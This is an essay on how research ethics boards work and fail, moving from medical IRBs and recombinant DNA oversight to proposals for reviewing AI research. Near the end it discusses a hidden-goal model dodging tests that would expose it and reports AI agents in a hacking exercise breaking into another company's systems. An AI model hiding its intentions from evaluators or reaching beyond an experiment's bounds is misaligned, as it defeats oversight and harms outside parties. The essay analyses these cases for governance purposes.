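A board's local precedent is better evidence than the Clinical Center investigators' excuse that someone had already used a procedure, because a committee has at least judged the earlier case. But it has a similar weakness, since a board that misjudged one study is likely to misjudge similar ones, and will feel more confident each time.

Boards also consider who the investigator is. At one meeting, an investigator needed the members to stretch the rules so that she could recruit suitable subjects. A psychologist on the board urged them to agree, partly because "she's very conscientious". The chair accepted that if it went wrong they would have to apologise to the government and "get our hand slapped". The psychologist may well have been right about her, and a distant board could not have known that. But Surgeon General Terry had reasoned the same way about NIH's grantees, and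 the government's lawyers had good grounds for rejecting that reasoning.

Stark calls boards "declarative groups" because a practice becomes acceptable when the board declares it so. She told Rubenstein that people have come to define ethical research as research that a board has approved, and that she doubts they should. She wanted to explore exempting oral history, observation and perhaps students' projects from review. Her doubt matters for judging boards, because if approval made a study ethical, no board could ever approve an unethical one, and its decisions could not be checked for ethical mistakes.

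### One study, fourteen boards

Researchers can test whether boards agree by comparing their decisions on the same plan, as they can when a study runs at many sites. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) used the correspondence from a quality-improvement study at 14 sites. Twelve boards approved the study through a shorter review, and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent.

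All the boards reviewed the same plan, so they must have differed in how they read the rules or saw their own patients. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* quotes Speers responding to another study of this kind. She thinks some differences are necessary because boards serve different patients, while others are avoidable and occur because boards don't know the regulations well. She considers most disagreements over exemption and expedited review avoidable, which would include the two boards' decisions to hold full meetings.

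Patel and colleagues looked at one low-risk study, but their result fits other research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to loosen the system, cites a review of 52 earlier studies that found boards varied widely in how fast they worked and what they decided, even on identical protocols.

People who run boards defend some of this variation. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, approached 60 boards at NIH-funded institutions and interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members for two hours each. All 46 preferred local review to a central board.

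Their best argument was local knowledge. One board received a plan to teach parenting skills to young mothers who were living without help from their families. The plan met almost every requirement, but the members knew that the hospital where the investigators intended to recruit took only private patients, so the poor mothers who stood to gain most would never hear of the study. The board asked the investigators to advertise in other clinics. A distant board would probably have approved the plan without noticing the problem.

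The interviewees also said that local boards reflect their communities' values. This argument was much less convincing, because none of them could give Klitzman a clear example of two communities with different values. He concluded that disagreements between boards came more from institutional history and the personalities of chairs and outspoken members than from community values.

The government has since decided that, for many studies, local knowledge does not justify repeating the review at every site. Since 2018, NIH has required a single board for the multisite studies it funds, and in 2020 the health department extended the rule to most of the other cooperative research it supports. In INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in heart patients, sites that accepted a central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for the other sites. Some of the sites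 that accepted central review still carried out parts of their own, and many found the new arrangement more work at first.

Using a single board removes the disagreement without showing which board was right. When fourteen boards review a plan, one may spot a danger the others missed, whereas a single board's mistake applies at every site. A single board is also further from the subjects. GAO talked to four university or hospital boards that reviewed studies for other institutions as well as their own. All four routinely visited research at their own institutions, but none did so at the others.

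### Why almost nobody measures protection

None of this shows whether boards make research subjects safer. GAO found that the two federal agencies responsible for boards had never tried to find out. These are the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research funded by the health department, and the FDA. In 1998 the department's inspector general had recommended work on performance measures, and in 2011 a presidential commission asked for something similar.

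The agencies have a reasonable excuse, because a board's effect is hard to measure. Serious injuries are rare, so even a poor board may go years without one. When a study goes well, the reason might be the board, the investigator, the sponsor or the nurses. If a board persuades an investigator to drop a dangerous procedure, there is no injury to count. An obvious experiment would be to let some studies start without review and compare the results, but the regulations forbid that for any study with much risk.

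Boards mostly measure what is easy to count. Nine of the 11 organisations that GAO questioned collected data on their performance, largely on how many research plans they handled and how fast. Three tracked unexpected problems, complaints or investigators who broke the rules. Only one surveyed research subjects about their experience. GAO chose these 11 for variety, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Boards in general probably do worse, since eight of the 11 had taken the extra step of getting accredited.

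A better method is to send boards an invented protocol with planted faults and see which boards notice. GAO did this in 2009, when it made up a medical device and submitted a plan for testing it to three independent boards, which review other organisations' research for a fee. One board approved the plan and later went out of business. Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but this test was more direct than any the responsible agencies had done. GAO also registered a fictitious board with OHRP, whose officials explained that they did not check whether registrations were true.

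Inspections are rare and don't measure how well boards protect people. OHRP carried out about seven a year from 2010 to 2021, with three or four people working on compliance. More than 1,600 organisations run boards within its remit, so at that rate it would need over two centuries to visit each of them once. The FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year. Both agencies check whether boards follow the regulations, for example by reading minutes and written procedures, so a board with good records could pass even if it had made a foolish decision.

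The choice of whom to inspect depends partly on unreliable figures. One organisation with eight boards reported the total number of protocols reviewed by all eight as the figure for each board, which made the organisation look eight times as busy as it was.

The health department agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included bringing people together to find ways to measure whether boards protect subjects. The department's advisory committee on research subjects approved its own recommendation on GAO's report in October 2023 (SACHRP 2023).

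### Jesse Gelsinger and Ellen Roche

Two deaths around 2000, both in studies that boards had approved, shaped opinion about boards more than any statistics did. The two deaths happened for different reasons.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Investigators later found that he had not been fully informed of the known risks. James Wilson, who led the research, directed a major institute at the university and had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit. The university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, licensed discoveries exclusively to the company and relied on it for research money. IFP, which describes these connections, adds that most of the people overseeing the trial were the university's own faculty.

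The researchers had also departed from the protocol and failed to report harmful effects properly, and nobody made them stop. So part of the failure came after approval, when a board depends on the investigator to tell it what is happening. The 1953 rules had the same weakness. Modern boards are entitled to be told about problems, but that helps only if the investigator reports them or someone checks for them.

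Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died on June 2, 2001 after inhaling a drug in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. Federal officials concluded that neither the researchers nor the review board had found the published reports linking the drug to lung damage. The review itself failed in this case, and a reviewer who repeated the literature search might have caught the omission.

The two deaths show that a board's approval guarantees little if its members lack the relevant facts, either because nobody looked for them or because someone with a stake in the trial did not pass them on. Two cases are too few to show how well thousands of other studies protected their subjects.

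### The crackdown of 1998 to 2001

By IFP's count, the health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. Writers often confuse these events. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed a book on the subject in 2023, wrote that after a 1998 death in a Johns Hopkins asthma study, Congress bullied Gary Ellis, the official in charge, into shutting down the university's research. *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a forum post that checks the dates, shows that this account combines two episodes that happened under different officials.

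The first episode began in June 1998, when the inspector general warned in a report that heavy workloads and conflicts of interest were straining boards' ability to protect subjects. Ellis, who ran OHRP's predecessor, the Office for Protection from Research Risks, responded by enforcing the rules much more strictly. In March 1999 his office suspended more than 1,000 studies at veterans' hospitals, and in May it stopped all research on people at Duke University's medical centre for four days. He left in June 2000, when OHRP replaced his office.

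The second episode followed Roche's death. On July 19, 2001, OHRP, by then led by Greg Koski, suspended all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins.

The crackdown started from a complaint that boards had too much to do, and it was well under way before either Gelsinger or Roche died. This contradicts Alexander's version, in which officials panicked over a death. Gelsinger died four months after the suspension at Duke, although IFP lists him among the scandals that provoked the federal "show of force".

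The crackdown gave universities a strong reason to fear the regulator. IFP says that inspectors in those years focused largely on small departures from procedure, such as a board's failure to document every step. Because universities could lose millions of dollars over paperwork, they hired people to manage it. At Northwestern, the board's staff grew from two in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007.

Sarah Babb, a sociologist whose work IFP draws on, argues that boards came to serve their institutions' need to avoid penalties more than they served research subjects. The incentives favored this, since a regulator could punish a university for approving a study with a defective form, but nobody punished it for delaying a good study by six months. The inspector general had complained that boards were overloaded, yet the remedy required much more documentation from them.

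The threat has since receded. OHRP officials say they did not restrict any board or institution over the breaches they found between 2010 and 2021. Universities could presumably be a little less cautious, but staff whose job is to prevent violations have little reason to suggest it, and they see the absence of penalties as success.

### The case that delay kills

*From Oversight to Overkill* (Strahan, 2023), a review of the book of the same name, mentions researchers' familiar everyday complaints about slow decisions, burdensome forms and online portals that "appear to have malevolent intent". Simon Whitney, the doctor and lawyer who wrote the book, once served on Stanford's board. He makes the more serious charge that boards and their regulators kill far more people than they save.

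According to Whitney's history, boards did tolerable work from 1974 until the crackdown in 1998. Their members were mostly senior doctors, who could be overprotective but knew the science. Administrators with no research experience then gained the real power, and the boards' aim became protecting the institution.

His most striking example, from the earlier period, is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase for heart attacks. British doctors could use common sense about how much to explain to a patient having a heart attack. American patients had to read and sign a four-page form, whose warnings included that aspirin might taste bad. Relative to its population, the United States recruited patients about a hundred times more slowly than Britain, and the trial finished six months late. The two drugs together nearly halved deaths, so Whitney estimates that about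 6,000 people died because of the delay.

In another of his cases, the regulator was at fault, not the board. Peter Pronovost was testing whether hospitals could prevent infections by having nurses remind doctors to follow a safety checklist. The Johns Hopkins board had let the study through with few conditions, but the regulator, OHRP, stopped it and demanded consent from patients who were mostly unconscious. Pronovost needed a more sensible regulator, which getting rid of boards would not have given him.

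Alexander extrapolated from such cases to suggest, with low confidence, that research delays caused by review kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. He compared this with the five unexpected deaths of research subjects that Whitney could find in 25 years. He also put the yearly cost of review at $1.6 billion, mostly for delays and compliance. He concluded that he would not prescribe review if it were a drug.

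Alexander had three main grounds for the larger number: the 6,000 deaths attributed to the delay of ISIS-2, an Australian estimate that delays in cancer trials caused 60 deaths a year there, and his own belief that boards caused tens of thousands of deaths by blocking trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID vaccines. The Australian figure, scaled up to the American population, comes to only about 800 deaths a year. ISIS-2 was a single, exceptionally successful trial. Boards would have to delay one or two discoveries of that size every year, or many smaller ones, to cause even 10,000 deaths a year. Blocking the COVID trials could account for tens of thousands of deaths, but only in a pandemic, and only if boards were the main obstacle and the trials would have brought vaccines forward by months.

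The estimate also assumes that doctors would act on a result as soon as it appeared. If hospitals take years to adopt a treatment, a six-month delay in the trial may cause fewer deaths than estimated.

The benefit of review is just as uncertain, because the five deaths are only those that boards failed to prevent, and nobody knows how many more people would have died without review. Whitney found no sign that more subjects died before 1998 than after, which is some evidence against the stricter rules after 1998 but not against having boards. IFP, more careful than Alexander, accepts that the ISIS-2 delay may have caused several thousand deaths but says that nobody can calculate the overall harm precisely.

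The basic point holds despite these objections. Delaying an effective treatment kills people, and their deaths matter as much as Gelsinger's, but no board has to answer for them. Even several hundred such deaths a year would be hard to justify by the injuries that boards are known to prevent.

### What the critics would change, and the replies

*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) describes the present era as one of "Hyper-Protectionism". In 2006 Evan Morris, a brain imaging researcher, wanted to be a subject in his own experiment on alcohol and to let his students watch. The board asked, "How will the investigator consent himself?" and approved the experiment only after the semester had ended. The paper calls for boards to explain their decisions, justify their risk estimates and accept limits on how much risk they try to remove.

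The question to Morris was silly, but NIH already restricted self-experiments in 1953, so caution about them is not a recent excess. IFP makes a stronger case against delays unrelated to safety. It describes a study of a rare disease that used only stored samples and posed almost no danger. Approval took two and a half years, the first six months of which were spent waiting for a university employee to draft the application.

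According to City Journal's *unblocking medical breakthroughs*, Whitney proposes reducing review boards' workload by letting them leave routine, low-risk research alone and examine only experiments with significant risk, as the original Clinical Research Committee at NIH did.

The Clinical Center's experience supports Whitney's idea of basing review on risk less well than Whitney suggests. The committee also received every study of healthy volunteers, however harmless, and Shannon found that the risk-based part of the system was failing. Whitney's idea could still work if someone other than the investigator judged the risk, as now happens with exemptions.

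Defenders of boards reply that the critics' stories are unrepresentative. Stark points out that a bureaucracy at its best runs smoothly, and nobody tells anecdotes about that. Morris and his co-authors acknowledge that they picked cases to illustrate their themes, including several from their own careers.

Researchers may also blame boards for delays they caused themselves. In the 14-site study, boards took 14 days on average to approve the plan, but the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear rules held up the investigators, so the boards may share the blame. Reviews took longer in a RAND survey of 263 boards cited by GAO, in which full review averaged about 25 days at government boards and 44 at universities. Waiting a month or so is reasonable when a board is checking a dangerous experiment, but too long for a questionnaire.

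Klitzman's interviewees defended boards by saying that investigators stop them in the corridor to discuss difficult plans before submitting them, and that these conversations build trust. If so, boards provide some protection before an application exists, which neither the critics' counts of delays nor GAO's inspections would measure. The only evidence is the word of people who run boards, and Klitzman warns that their beliefs are not necessarily accurate. But their account is consistent with Stark's observation that reviews went better where boards and investigators talked to each other.

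Stark would rather change local practice than federal rules. Some of the universities she studied recruited researchers who had quarrelled with the review board to serve on it. One such researcher, a statistician she calls Ken, joined to "set these people straight". He urged his fellow members to advise on research designs without demanding changes, and came to think that he'd had a lot to learn too.

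### Who pays the board

A university board reviews the work of colleagues whose grants help to support the institution. Federal rules address board members' conflicts of interest but do not require boards to manage the institution's own. Some board members do not follow the rules that apply to them. Eric Campbell and colleagues, whose 2015 survey GAO cites, asked board members at academic institutions about their ties to industry. Among those who had had a conflict, 20 per cent did not always disclose it, down from 45 per cent in 2005, and 25 per cent had voted on a study in which they had one.

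Independent boards avoid university politics. They made up 2 per cent of American boards in 2021 but reviewed 48 per cent of the drug research in the FDA's data, up from 25 per cent in 2012. FDA officials thought the pandemic might have exaggerated the rise, because it disrupted hospitals and universities. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled 92 per cent of the independent boards' share, or about 44 per cent of all the drug research in the data.

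These companies charge for reviews, and a customer who dislikes the service can go elsewhere. Most of the experts GAO consulted worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might make such boards less attentive to possible harms. Some boards told GAO that they keep sales staff out of meetings and bar members from owning shares in the company. These rules may keep sales staff from pressuring reviewers, but the reviewers still know that their employer is paid by the people whose plans they judge.

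Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), said private equity's takeover of boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO's own evidence was more mixed. Some of the people it interviewed said investors' money had paid for better training and well-qualified staff. Nobody had data showing that subjects fared better or worse under commercial boards.

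IFP sees the competition as an advantage. It wants federally funded investigators to be free to choose any board that meets federal requirements, inside or outside their university. An outside board would have had no reason to protect the University of Pennsylvania's investment in Gelsinger's trial. It would also have seen many more similar studies than a university board that reviews one a year.

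But investigators would be choosing the board that reviews them. A researcher who faced awkward questions from one board could take the next plan to another, and the subjects, who have the most to lose from a bad choice, would have no say. IFP relies on accreditation to maintain standards, but some of GAO's experts say accreditors focus on policies and paperwork, and do not audit boards' decisions or talk to the people in the studies.

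## Risks to people outside the experiment

The subjects of a medical study have a board, however imperfect, whose job is to think about them, but most of the people an AI experiment might hurt do not, partly because of the federal rules for IRBs.

The Common Rule requires a board to check that the risks to subjects are reasonable, given the benefits they may get and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same paragraph, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board weighing risks should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). A board can therefore count the value of the knowledge in a study's favour but can't count the harm that somebody might do with it.

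The exclusion does keep boards out of some arguments they would handle badly. Without it, members could reject a study of a welfare programme because they feared that politicians would use the results to justify cutting the programme. Boards have no particular skill at predicting what governments will do, and if they blocked the study, the researcher could not show that their prediction was wrong.

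For AI, however, the exclusion leaves most of what people worry about outside review. A university laboratory might train a model on published virology papers and public gene sequences to predict which mutations would help a virus spread. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom an investigator studies by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private information or tissue. The laboratory would do neither, so no board would have to see the plan, even if federal money paid for the work. Someone could later use the model to make a more dangerous virus and harm people who had no part in the research.

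The laboratory then wants to know how useful its model is, so it asks twenty students to plan an experiment with the model's help and scores their answers. Because the students are human subjects, a board might ask whether they know what they are agreeing to and whether the laboratory will keep their scores private to spare them embarrassment. But it should not ask what would happen if the study succeeded and the public learned how much the model helps someone with worse intentions, so its review would not cover the risk to people outside the study.

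Many AI projects use data about people but often still fall outside the rules for research on human subjects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford University's do not count the study of an algorithm, as opposed to human behaviour, as human-subjects research. Removing names from medical records can also take a project outside the rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser object in *We've Been Here Before* that few people agreed to let anyone train a model on their records or faces, and that large computing projects routinely break promises of privacy even when the data carry no names.

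### How far a board can look beyond its subjects

Some boards consider outsiders anyway, and the health department's advisory committee on research subjects (SACHRP) wants all of them to. Its *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that boards try to reduce any risk to outsiders that is greater than the risks of daily life. From 1975, the government paid reparations for the Tuskegee study to people outside it: 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the study.

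The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) recognized that boards could not consider every possible harm, so it suggested a limit based on causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. If researchers infect a volunteer who then infects a relative at home, the relative's illness is proximal and the board should weigh it. If the relative's doctor treats the illness with an unusual drug that turns out to be toxic, the poisoning is remote and the board should ignore it. SACHRP acknowledges that a causally remote harm can still be highly probable.

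The same test would divide the risks of AI in an odd place. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks into a stranger's bank account during an experiment, the harm is proximal. If the researchers publish the agent and a criminal uses it for the same break-in a year later, the harm is remote, although the stranger loses as much money. Boards that followed the recommendation would consider accidents during an experiment but not later misuse, and they would consider accidents only in studies with human subjects, because they would not receive the plans for other studies. The recommendation is also only advice, and SACHRP (2022) notes that its documents do not represent the department's official policy.

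### Recombinant DNA

Biologists ran into a similar mismatch in the early 1970s, when they learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They were experimenting on bacteria, which needed no protection, but a microbe that escaped with a gene for cancer or antibiotic resistance could have harmed laboratory staff and anyone living nearby.

In 1974 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop some recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the dangers. David Baltimore of MIT, a member of the group, recalled that for certain experiments "we didn't want to see them done at all". In February 1975, biologists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and recommended matching the precautions to the risk of each kind of experiment. The federal guidelines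 of June 1976, which bound researchers with NIH funding, drew heavily on these recommendations.

Research institutions apply the guidelines through institutional biosafety committees. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes how these committees worked at the time. Each had at least five members, like an IRB, but at least two had to come from outside the institution, while an IRB needed only one. NIH sorted microbes and toxins into four risk groups and experiments into six levels. A scientist who wanted to make a dangerous microbe resistant to a drug that doctors needed to treat it had to get approval from the committee and the NIH Director. A scientist who wanted to breed genetically altered mice under basic containment only had to notify the committee when starting.

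Assigning biology experiments to levels addresses much of what went wrong at the Clinical Center, where the investigator was the first to judge whether a hazard was unusual. A biologist could still misdescribe an experiment, but a colleague could check which level it belonged to.

NIH's guidelines did not satisfy everyone who lived near the laboratories. On the evening the government announced them, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on the research, much of which was planned for Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," the mayor said. University researchers, local doctors, city officials and other residents then spent months working out rules through a new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The research faced a complete ban if they failed to produce rules the city council could accept.

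The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. On some evenings, scientists explained their experiments to people with no scientific training, and on others, supporters of rival safety rules argued their cases. The board went further than NIH by calling for a five-person biohazards committee for the city and regular inspections of laboratories. The council passed the resulting ordinance unanimously in February 1977.

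The ordinance applied to research within the city limits, whoever paid for it, so it was already in force when biotechnology companies started to appear there. It also gave the neighbours something close to consent, because the city council could refuse on behalf of everyone who might catch an escaped microbe. An IRB could not ask each of them to sign a form. This worked because most of the people at risk from a leak lived nearby. An AI model can harm people anywhere, and no council represents everyone it might affect.

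### Was Asilomar enough?

Aidinoff and Kaiser, two historians of science, conclude that self-policing by researchers has rarely if ever been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. Scientists often praise Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves, but Aidinoff and Kaiser think this leaves out Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other cities where residents argued over the rules before accepting them. They want people from outside the field to share in the oversight, with regular reviews as the technology and its uses change.

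Aidinoff and Kaiser give the example of Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission. Some refused, and nobody could make them comply. Physicists in the Soviet Union noticed that fewer American papers on fission were appearing, took this as confirmation that the subject had military uses, and pressed their own government harder to pursue it. Aidinoff and Kaiser also discuss the lie detector, which judges and scientists largely kept out of American courtrooms. Employers outside the federal government were nonetheless giving more than a million lie-detector tests a year by 1983.

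In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) takes a more favorable view of Asilomar. The moratorium was voluntary, yet university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it. Vermeer contrasts this with 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His work breached China's regulations and went ahead despite earlier calls for a moratorium, and other researchers who knew about it did not stop it. Some leading scientists then called for a new moratorium, while others thought it would not help.

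The two accounts differ partly over who attended Asilomar. Vermeer counts lawyers, journalists and officials among the roughly 140 participants, while Aidinoff and Kaiser stress that nearly all of them were life scientists. Both agree that the biologists stopped. A voluntary pause can evidently hold for a while if almost everyone who could break it shares the concern behind it. AI researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, so this precedent offers little reassurance for AI.

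Aidinoff and Kaiser have weaker evidence that outside oversight did better. Cambridge became a centre of biotechnology, nicknamed "Genetown", and they credit the clear rules and public trust that came from the debate. Cambridge does show that strict local rules need not drive research away. But Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, and the industry's growth is not evidence that the inspections prevented an accident.

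### Stanford's review of harm to society

Around 2020, a Stanford group led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein set up a board called the Ethics and Society Review to look for harm that AI projects might do to people not involved in them. Like the Surgeon General in 1966, the group made funding depend on review. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release its grants until researchers had completed the process.

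Applicants wrote a statement of at least a page on the risks their projects posed to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on how they would reduce those risks. The institute first judged the proposals' scientific merit and sent the panel only those it wanted to fund. At least two professors, one from a related field and one from a different field, read each proposal, scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The whole panel then met to discuss the most worrying cases. It passed some projects at once and required other applicants to respond to the comments, sometimes more than once. The panel could recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision, much as the directors did at the Clinical Center.

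Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, roughly as investigators in Bethesda had done with nonstandard procedures. The designers soon had to change the instructions to require applicants to explain how the design of the project would reduce the risk.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One of the large projects was a set of AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whose data the system would learn from. It also noticed that a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect the poorer students who most often drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms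 with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on educational equity.

Another team was building a sensor to detect stress at work, and realised that employers or repressive governments could use it for surveillance. After some discussion, the team promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper it published. The panel thought this was appropriate to the level of risk. The explanations might influence other engineers, but they seem unlikely to stop an employer who wants to spy on staff.

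Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that applicants and the panel raised about the 35 small projects. Applicants most often discussed unrepresentative data, in 18 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to particular groups, in 11. Its next most common concerns, raised in eight each, were the need to involve a wider range of people in the design and dual use, meaning that someone could turn the technology to harmful ends. On 26 of the 35 projects, the panel identified a risk that the applicants had missed. This is the best evidence that the review added something, because it comes from the documents rather than from opinions of the process.

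The designers sorted the comments into 14 themes, none of which was loss of control over an AI system. University projects of that period may not have warranted such comments. But a panel finds the risks its members know how to look for, and this one drew on departments such as anthropology, philosophy and medicine as well as computer science. A board for the most capable models would need some members who know how such models fail.

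The designers also surveyed the researchers on the small grants, and 58 per cent of those who replied said the review had influenced the design of their project. The figure was 67 per cent among those who had to answer the panel's comments. These results are encouraging for a review that often involved only writing a page and reading two sets of comments, but they are self-reported, and researchers on 12 of the 35 projects did not reply. Nobody had measured the participants' views on ethics beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because of the review. The designers also arranged interviews with 16 of the researchers. Only four could name a specific change they had made, though six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work.

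A change in a project's design also does not necessarily reduce harm. No one followed the projects to find out whether the tutors neglected poor students or the sensors reached people who would misuse them, and with only 41 projects and no comparison group, it would have been hard to learn much from the answers. In the survey, 73 per cent of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits researchers but may not benefit the public.

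All the survey respondents said they would go through the review again, but 37 per cent of those who had passed without having to respond to the review would do so only if required. That is a good reason to make such a review compulsory, since the people who would skip it may not have the safest projects.

Opinions differed more on whether the panel should be able to reject a project. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several. Eleven interviewees accepted a veto for especially troubling proposals, although five of them wanted the panel to try hard to fix a project first. Some engineers feared that a veto would block research on important questions because of what the answers might lead to. One argued that worrying outcomes made the research more important. This is also the best argument for the Common Rule's exclusion, and it has some force in AI, where researchers often have to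 build or provoke a dangerous ability to learn how to guard against it. The argument is weaker when the project would give everyone the same ability.

Refusing a grant might not have stopped the research. Stanford's researchers could look for money elsewhere, and an AI company does not need a university grant.

### Jordan's committee, and what came of it

In 2019, Sara Jordan, then a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, proposed something closer to a national system. Jordan thought biosafety committees, which deal with uncertain dangers to the public, were a better model than the "IRB for AI" that others had called for. Each institution would have an AI committee with at least seven members, including experts in AI and at least one person from outside. A federal committee would examine the riskiest projects. Institutions would file assurances with the government, as they do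 for IRBs, and the public could look up projects in a register like those for clinical trials.

Jordan copied the biosafety committees' levels of review almost line for line.

| Review required | Recombinant DNA in 2019 | Proposed AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Local committee and federal body | Making a microbe resistant to a drug needed to control it | Systems in the two highest risk groups; releasing a system without a reliable off switch |
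| Local committee, with federal advice on containment | Cloning extremely potent toxins | Releasing a self-replicating system into a loosely controlled network |
| Local committee and IRB, with federal review before anyone takes part | Putting recombinant DNA into a person | Pilot studies of adaptive systems with healthy volunteers |
| Local committee, before the work starts | Testing altered microbes on animals under more than basic containment | Laboratory tests with no human or animal contact |
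| Notice to local committee | Breeding altered rodents under basic containment | Taking apart an existing system to see how it works |
| None | Buying altered rodents | Classroom demonstrations off the network; buying commercial AI to study it |

The table uses four risk groups for AI. The lowest contains games that adjust to the player. The second contains programs that help doctors diagnose illness, as well as autocorrect, because it may weaken people's spelling and grammar. The third contains machines that form emotional bonds with people, and the highest contains superintelligent systems that could copy themselves beyond human control.

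These risk groups no longer work well because a single general-purpose model can correct spelling, suggest a diagnosis and break into a computer network, which places it in several groups at once. A more serious problem is that AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, whereas biologists usually know which microbe they are working with before they start. A committee assigning a new model to a risk group in advance would be guessing, and would have to review its decision once the model existed.

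AI is also harder to contain, because a biosafety committee can inspect a freezer, but a model is a file that someone can copy. Vermeer argues that knowledge and software are far harder to govern than physical materials, so effective controls tend to focus on the materials. Even so, Vermeer thinks the way genetic engineering is governed might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm.

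Jordan also based the federal tier on an NIH committee whose role was already changing. Until April 2019, the 15-member committee held public hearings on the recombinant DNA projects that raised the most concern. NIH then renamed it and gave it a broader role in discussing new technologies. Jordan still wanted an AI version, but only for the riskiest projects, because a single federal body could not keep up with every project.

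Congress has not created such a body. Much of the later work has instead tried to adapt IRBs to health research that uses AI, as *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, by Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, recommends. A group of institutions working with PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research, has written a worksheet to help boards decide whether reusing a dataset involves human subjects. PRIM&R's *Big Data IRB Collaborative* offers the worksheet to others. More recently, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) proposed matching the review of a health project to its stage of development and its possible effect on people, which is similar in spirit to Jordan's levels.

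These improvements are sensible for hospitals, but they apply to research that already involves patients or their data, so the virus model in the earlier example would still go unreviewed. The old limit on what IRBs review is a problem even within medicine. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* raises the case of an AI system that uses trial data to make racially biased recommendations about treatment or insurance, and notes that some people would consider this outside an IRB's authority.

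### AI systems as the subjects

Jordan wanted one committee member to speak "for" AI as its abilities grew, much as a vet speaks for laboratory animals. Others have since suggested review boards that would treat the AI systems themselves as research subjects. One reason is that some systems might have good or bad experiences, in which case an experiment could harm them. Another is that a record of fair treatment might make a future system with bad aims more willing to bargain with people than to work against them. Such a board could ask researchers to avoid needlessly distressing tests, watch for signs of distress and stop if they saw any.

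Consent is much harder to apply to AI models than the duty to avoid harm. Companies train their models to be helpful, so a model's agreement may mean very little. If researchers honoured every refusal, a model hiding its intentions could refuse the tests most likely to expose it. They could let each model refuse only a small share of experiments, but it might use its refusals on those same tests. Many safety tests work only if the model does not know it is being tested, so telling it everything would spoil them. Researchers also run many copies of a model at once, and it is unclear whether one copy can agree on behalf of the rest. IRBs sometimes allow researchers to deceive human subjects and explain afterwards, but by then the copy that took part may no longer be running.

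## Reviewing experiments inside AI companies: the trigger, the reviewers and the power to stop

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came from an experiment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its next model, OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

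A committee like the Clinical Center's might have asked beforehand whether the agents could reach other people's computers, but only if someone had sent it the plan.

### What would trigger a review

NIH required review of procedures that were nonstandard or unusually hazardous, and investigators too often decided that theirs were neither. Some proposals for AI avoid that judgment by using a number an auditor can check, such as how many arithmetic operations were used to train a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal rules from the advocacy group ARI, would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

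However, the count measures an experiment's size, not its danger. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A committee that reviewed only larger runs would have missed these models. It might still have reviewed the very strongest ones, because "most" leaves room for a few bigger models, as a commenter points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

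Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June.

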